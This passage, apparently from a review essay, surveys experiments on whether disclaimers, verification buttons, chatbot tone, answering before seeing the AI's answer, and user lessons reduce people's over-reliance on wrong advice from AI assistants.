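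In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested reminders at the end of an AI tutor's messages in a university database course. They conclude that the reminders may reduce over-reliance on wrong advice. However, the tutor often gave poor explanations for the question they analysed, so students who were reluctant to follow any of its advice would also have seemed to show good judgement. After using the tutor, 42% of the students who saw reminders kept their first answer, compared with 36% of the others.

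A stronger appeal for scepticism did not help in Peters and Scharlau (2025), *Interacting with fallible AI*. They asked 131 people to sort geometric shapes into two types, or to judge whether pictures were real or AI-generated. Each person did the task once alone and again with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice's accuracy started at about 90%, fell steadily to 45%, then returned to 90%.

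Before the second session, both groups were told that the AI performed well but could make errors. One group also read that human intuition is useful for spotting these errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. With the AI's advice, this group's ability to sort the pictures improved by 0.85 in *d′*, compared with 0.89 for the other group. The group told to be cautious gained slightly less from correct advice and may have lost slightly less from wrong advice.

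The two groups also accepted the advice at almost the same rates. The cautious group gave the same answer as the AI 85.1% of the time when it was right and 44.2% when it was wrong, compared with 85.9% and 46.0% for the other group. From these rates, the *d′* for telling right advice from wrong is about 1.2 in both groups. Peters and Scharlau ran four versions of the experiment, and the instruction seemed to help in only one. Overall, it seems to have made no difference, with a slight tendency to do harm.

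Participants noticed when the advice became much worse. They reported less trust and more distrust, and these ratings did not recover when the advice improved. But their performance with the AI returned to its earlier level, and so did how much they said they used the advice. People's beliefs about an AI can therefore change for some time without a matching change in how they use it.

Warnings were more effective in other experiments. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had participants diagnose a fictitious disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. Participants received advice from an AI whose errors were always in the same direction. In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others read that it was right 80% of the time. Those who read about errors followed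 fewer of its wrong suggestions and were less likely to repeat its errors when they later worked without it.

The two descriptions contain the same information, so the difference cannot come from better knowledge of the AI. The wording about errors probably made people more willing to look for themselves. That was a good strategy here because they could do the task well without help. In the second experiment, a more general warning also reduced how much people adopted the AI's errors. In the third, people who had read a warning still made more mistakes with the AI than people who worked alone.

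This may explain why results on warnings conflict. A warning can prompt users to apply a skill they already have, such as counting cells or rereading an argument, but it can't teach them that skill. The Estonian students who read about ChatGPT's weaknesses still had to find the errors in its maths. The charity treasurer can act on "check this total" because she has a bank statement to compare it with. If a similar warning appears under an explanation of tax law, she has nothing to check the explanation against.

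A warning may also lead users to ask the AI for more help. In a classroom experiment with 252 pupils, described in *Warning about AI fallibility increases help-seeking in a math intelligent tutor*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) found that pupils sought more help after learning that the tutor's AI character could make mistakes. Researchers who expect warnings to reduce AI use could miss part of their effect.

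### Friendly chatbots and the decision to check

Companies also influence users through an assistant's tone. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were testing an AI health assistant, which then gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the assistant seeming less like a machine, since people tend to see machines as mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement.

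The experiment also tested three ways of prompting people to check information. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had a button they could click to check it, and some had to click the button before continuing. A fourth group had none of these. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that the icon alone did not reduce trust. Only people who clicked a button became more sceptical, and nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it.

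Every answer in this experiment was false, so any increase in doubt counted as an improvement. Liao and Sundar's results cannot show whether the button would also have confirmed true answers. Some participants clicked the button by choice and may have been more suspicious from the start. The experiment still gives good reason not to rely on a small icon, which most users of chat assistants will have seen many times.

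In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that answered half of them correctly. The chatbot was neutral with some participants, while with others it used emojis and began with "Amazing question!" Participants could check its answers however they liked, including by asking it more questions, searching the web or opening another AI tool, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

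Checking was mostly a fixed habit. Across the six questions, 82 people visited ordinary web pages every time, and 63 never did. The correctness of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether people checked it. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit outside pages. Yazan and colleagues measured this trust after the task, although they treat it as something participants brought with them. Some participants may have reported low trust because their checks had just revealed errors.

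Participants were more likely to visit web pages when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. But people who thought so also rejected its answers more often, whether the answers were right or wrong, so this belief worked largely as general suspicion.

The paper's main claim about tone is that warmth makes people agree more with wrong answers. The warm chatbot roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer (*p* = .03), but it raised the odds of agreeing with a right answer by almost as much (*p* = .057). Only the first effect was statistically significant. Together they fit a criterion shift, in which people become more willing to agree whether the answer is right or wrong, but the combined effect on all answers was not statistically significant.

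In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people who visited more web pages were no more accurate, whereas in Kim's experiment people who opened a link tended to answer more accurately. The choice of questions probably matters. Yazan and colleagues looked for questions on which online sources conflict or only partly fit the question. One asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress from Champawat in India, but the chatbot answered the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is a genus, not a single animal. A user can find many pages about how many people mosquitoes kill and mistake them for confirmation.

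Participants who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues recommend doing so. However, individual participants were no more accurate on the questions where they used these tools more. People who often consult other tools may simply be more careful.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A product can also make users think before it shows them an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people and an AI that was not a language model. They called the approach "cognitive forcing", a term from research on medical decisions. In one design, people made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, and could then change it. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in a third, they saw it only if they asked.

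These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who do not, though the second group may need the help more.

Users who answer before seeing the AI's answer have something to compare it with. If a treasurer reads a creased receipt as £71 and the assistant reads it as £11, she knows to check that receipt again. If she sees the assistant's £11 first, she may read it as £11 too. When she answers first and the assistant agrees, she also has better evidence that the figure is right than if she had only approved the assistant's.

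A user who works out her own answer before seeing the assistant's must do the work herself. If she has 200 receipts, reading them all first would leave the assistant little to do except add them up, although she could read a random 20. Few people would write their own summary of a 40-page contract to judge an assistant's version. For long tasks, a user could write down a few facts the result must contain, such as the notice period, before opening the result.

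People who have committed to an answer may also defend it. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people who disagreed with an AI mostly kept their own judgement, although the AI was usually right. Requiring users to answer first could therefore replace some over-reliance with under-reliance.

Recent experiments with language models have had people answer on their own before using the model, but have not tested whether this helps. Everyone in the logic and jar experiment answered first, so Bo and colleagues could not measure the effect. Answering first was not enough to prevent over-reliance, since people who saw plain advice still switched to 56% of the wrong answers that differed from theirs. The database students also answered alone before they used the tutor. Their scores then fell by an average of a tenth of the marks for the question, while their confidence rose by almost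 one point out of seven.

Leaving out the AI's final answer is a more demanding form of the same idea, and Bo and colleagues did compare it with plain advice. On the jars, participants had to finish the calculation themselves. They moved more than halfway towards the advice only 45% of the time, whether or not it was better than their own guess. With plain advice, participants did so 80% of the time when it was better and 61% when it was not. Those who had to finish the calculation also took nearly twice as long over the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first guess. Many seem to have decided that the last sum was not worth the effort and so ignored useful advice.

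### Changing the product or teaching the user

Warnings, sources and other aids built into a product reach people who would never take a lesson on language models. They appear while users are reading the answer, so users do not have to remember anything. The company can also update the aids when it releases a new model.

The main worry about disclaimers is alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that usually prove unfounded. Bo and colleagues expect disclaimers to lose their effect this way, but their experiment took about ten minutes, which was too short to test it. There is still good reason to expect it. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, a disclaimer under every answer appears with 49 right answers for each wrong one and does not help users tell them apart.

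A warning that appears only on riskier answers would be more informative than one shown on every answer. Companies could base it on the model's internal confidence, which separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers did in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. It could raise *d′*, and users might take longer to tire of it because they would see it less often. But they might also treat every answer without a warning as safe.

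The company that makes the product also decides which aids users see. Bo's participants rated all three aids as less helpful than plain advice, and Kim's participants thought answers with explanations were better justified, whether the answers were right or wrong. A company competing for satisfied users therefore has a reason to keep the fluent explanation and the friendly tone, and to shrink the warning to an icon. European law limits this freedom for high-risk systems, but not for most private uses of a chat assistant.

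Teaching does not depend on the vendor's cooperation. Someone who has learned to check whether a linked page supports the claim can do so with any assistant that gives links. The weakness is that people forget what they learned, as the experiments on refutation texts showed when readers had to apply them after a longer gap. Somebody also has to organise the lessons, and many people use chat assistants at home, with no school or employer to do this.

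An aid may work only if people are taught to use it. Links improved participants' judgement in Kim's experiment even though about three in five never opened one. A lesson could encourage more people to open them, but the gain looks modest. Participants accepted about 73% of wrong answers that came with links, and the figure would still have been 63% if everyone had done as well as those who opened a link. Lessons would also have to teach people what to look for on the linked page.

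Products could remove some of that work by quoting the sentence that supposedly supports each claim, so that users do not have to open a page and search for it. Teaching could then focus on comparing the claim with the quotation, a skill that is narrower than knowing where each model fails and stays useful longer.

None of these experiments compared an aid with a lesson. To do so, researchers could randomly assign users to get a lesson, an aid, both or neither, have them judge a mixture of right and wrong answers over several weeks, and remove the aid halfway through. If users who lost the aid then accepted as many wrong answers as those who never had it, the aid had supported their judgement without teaching them anything they could use with a product that lacks it.
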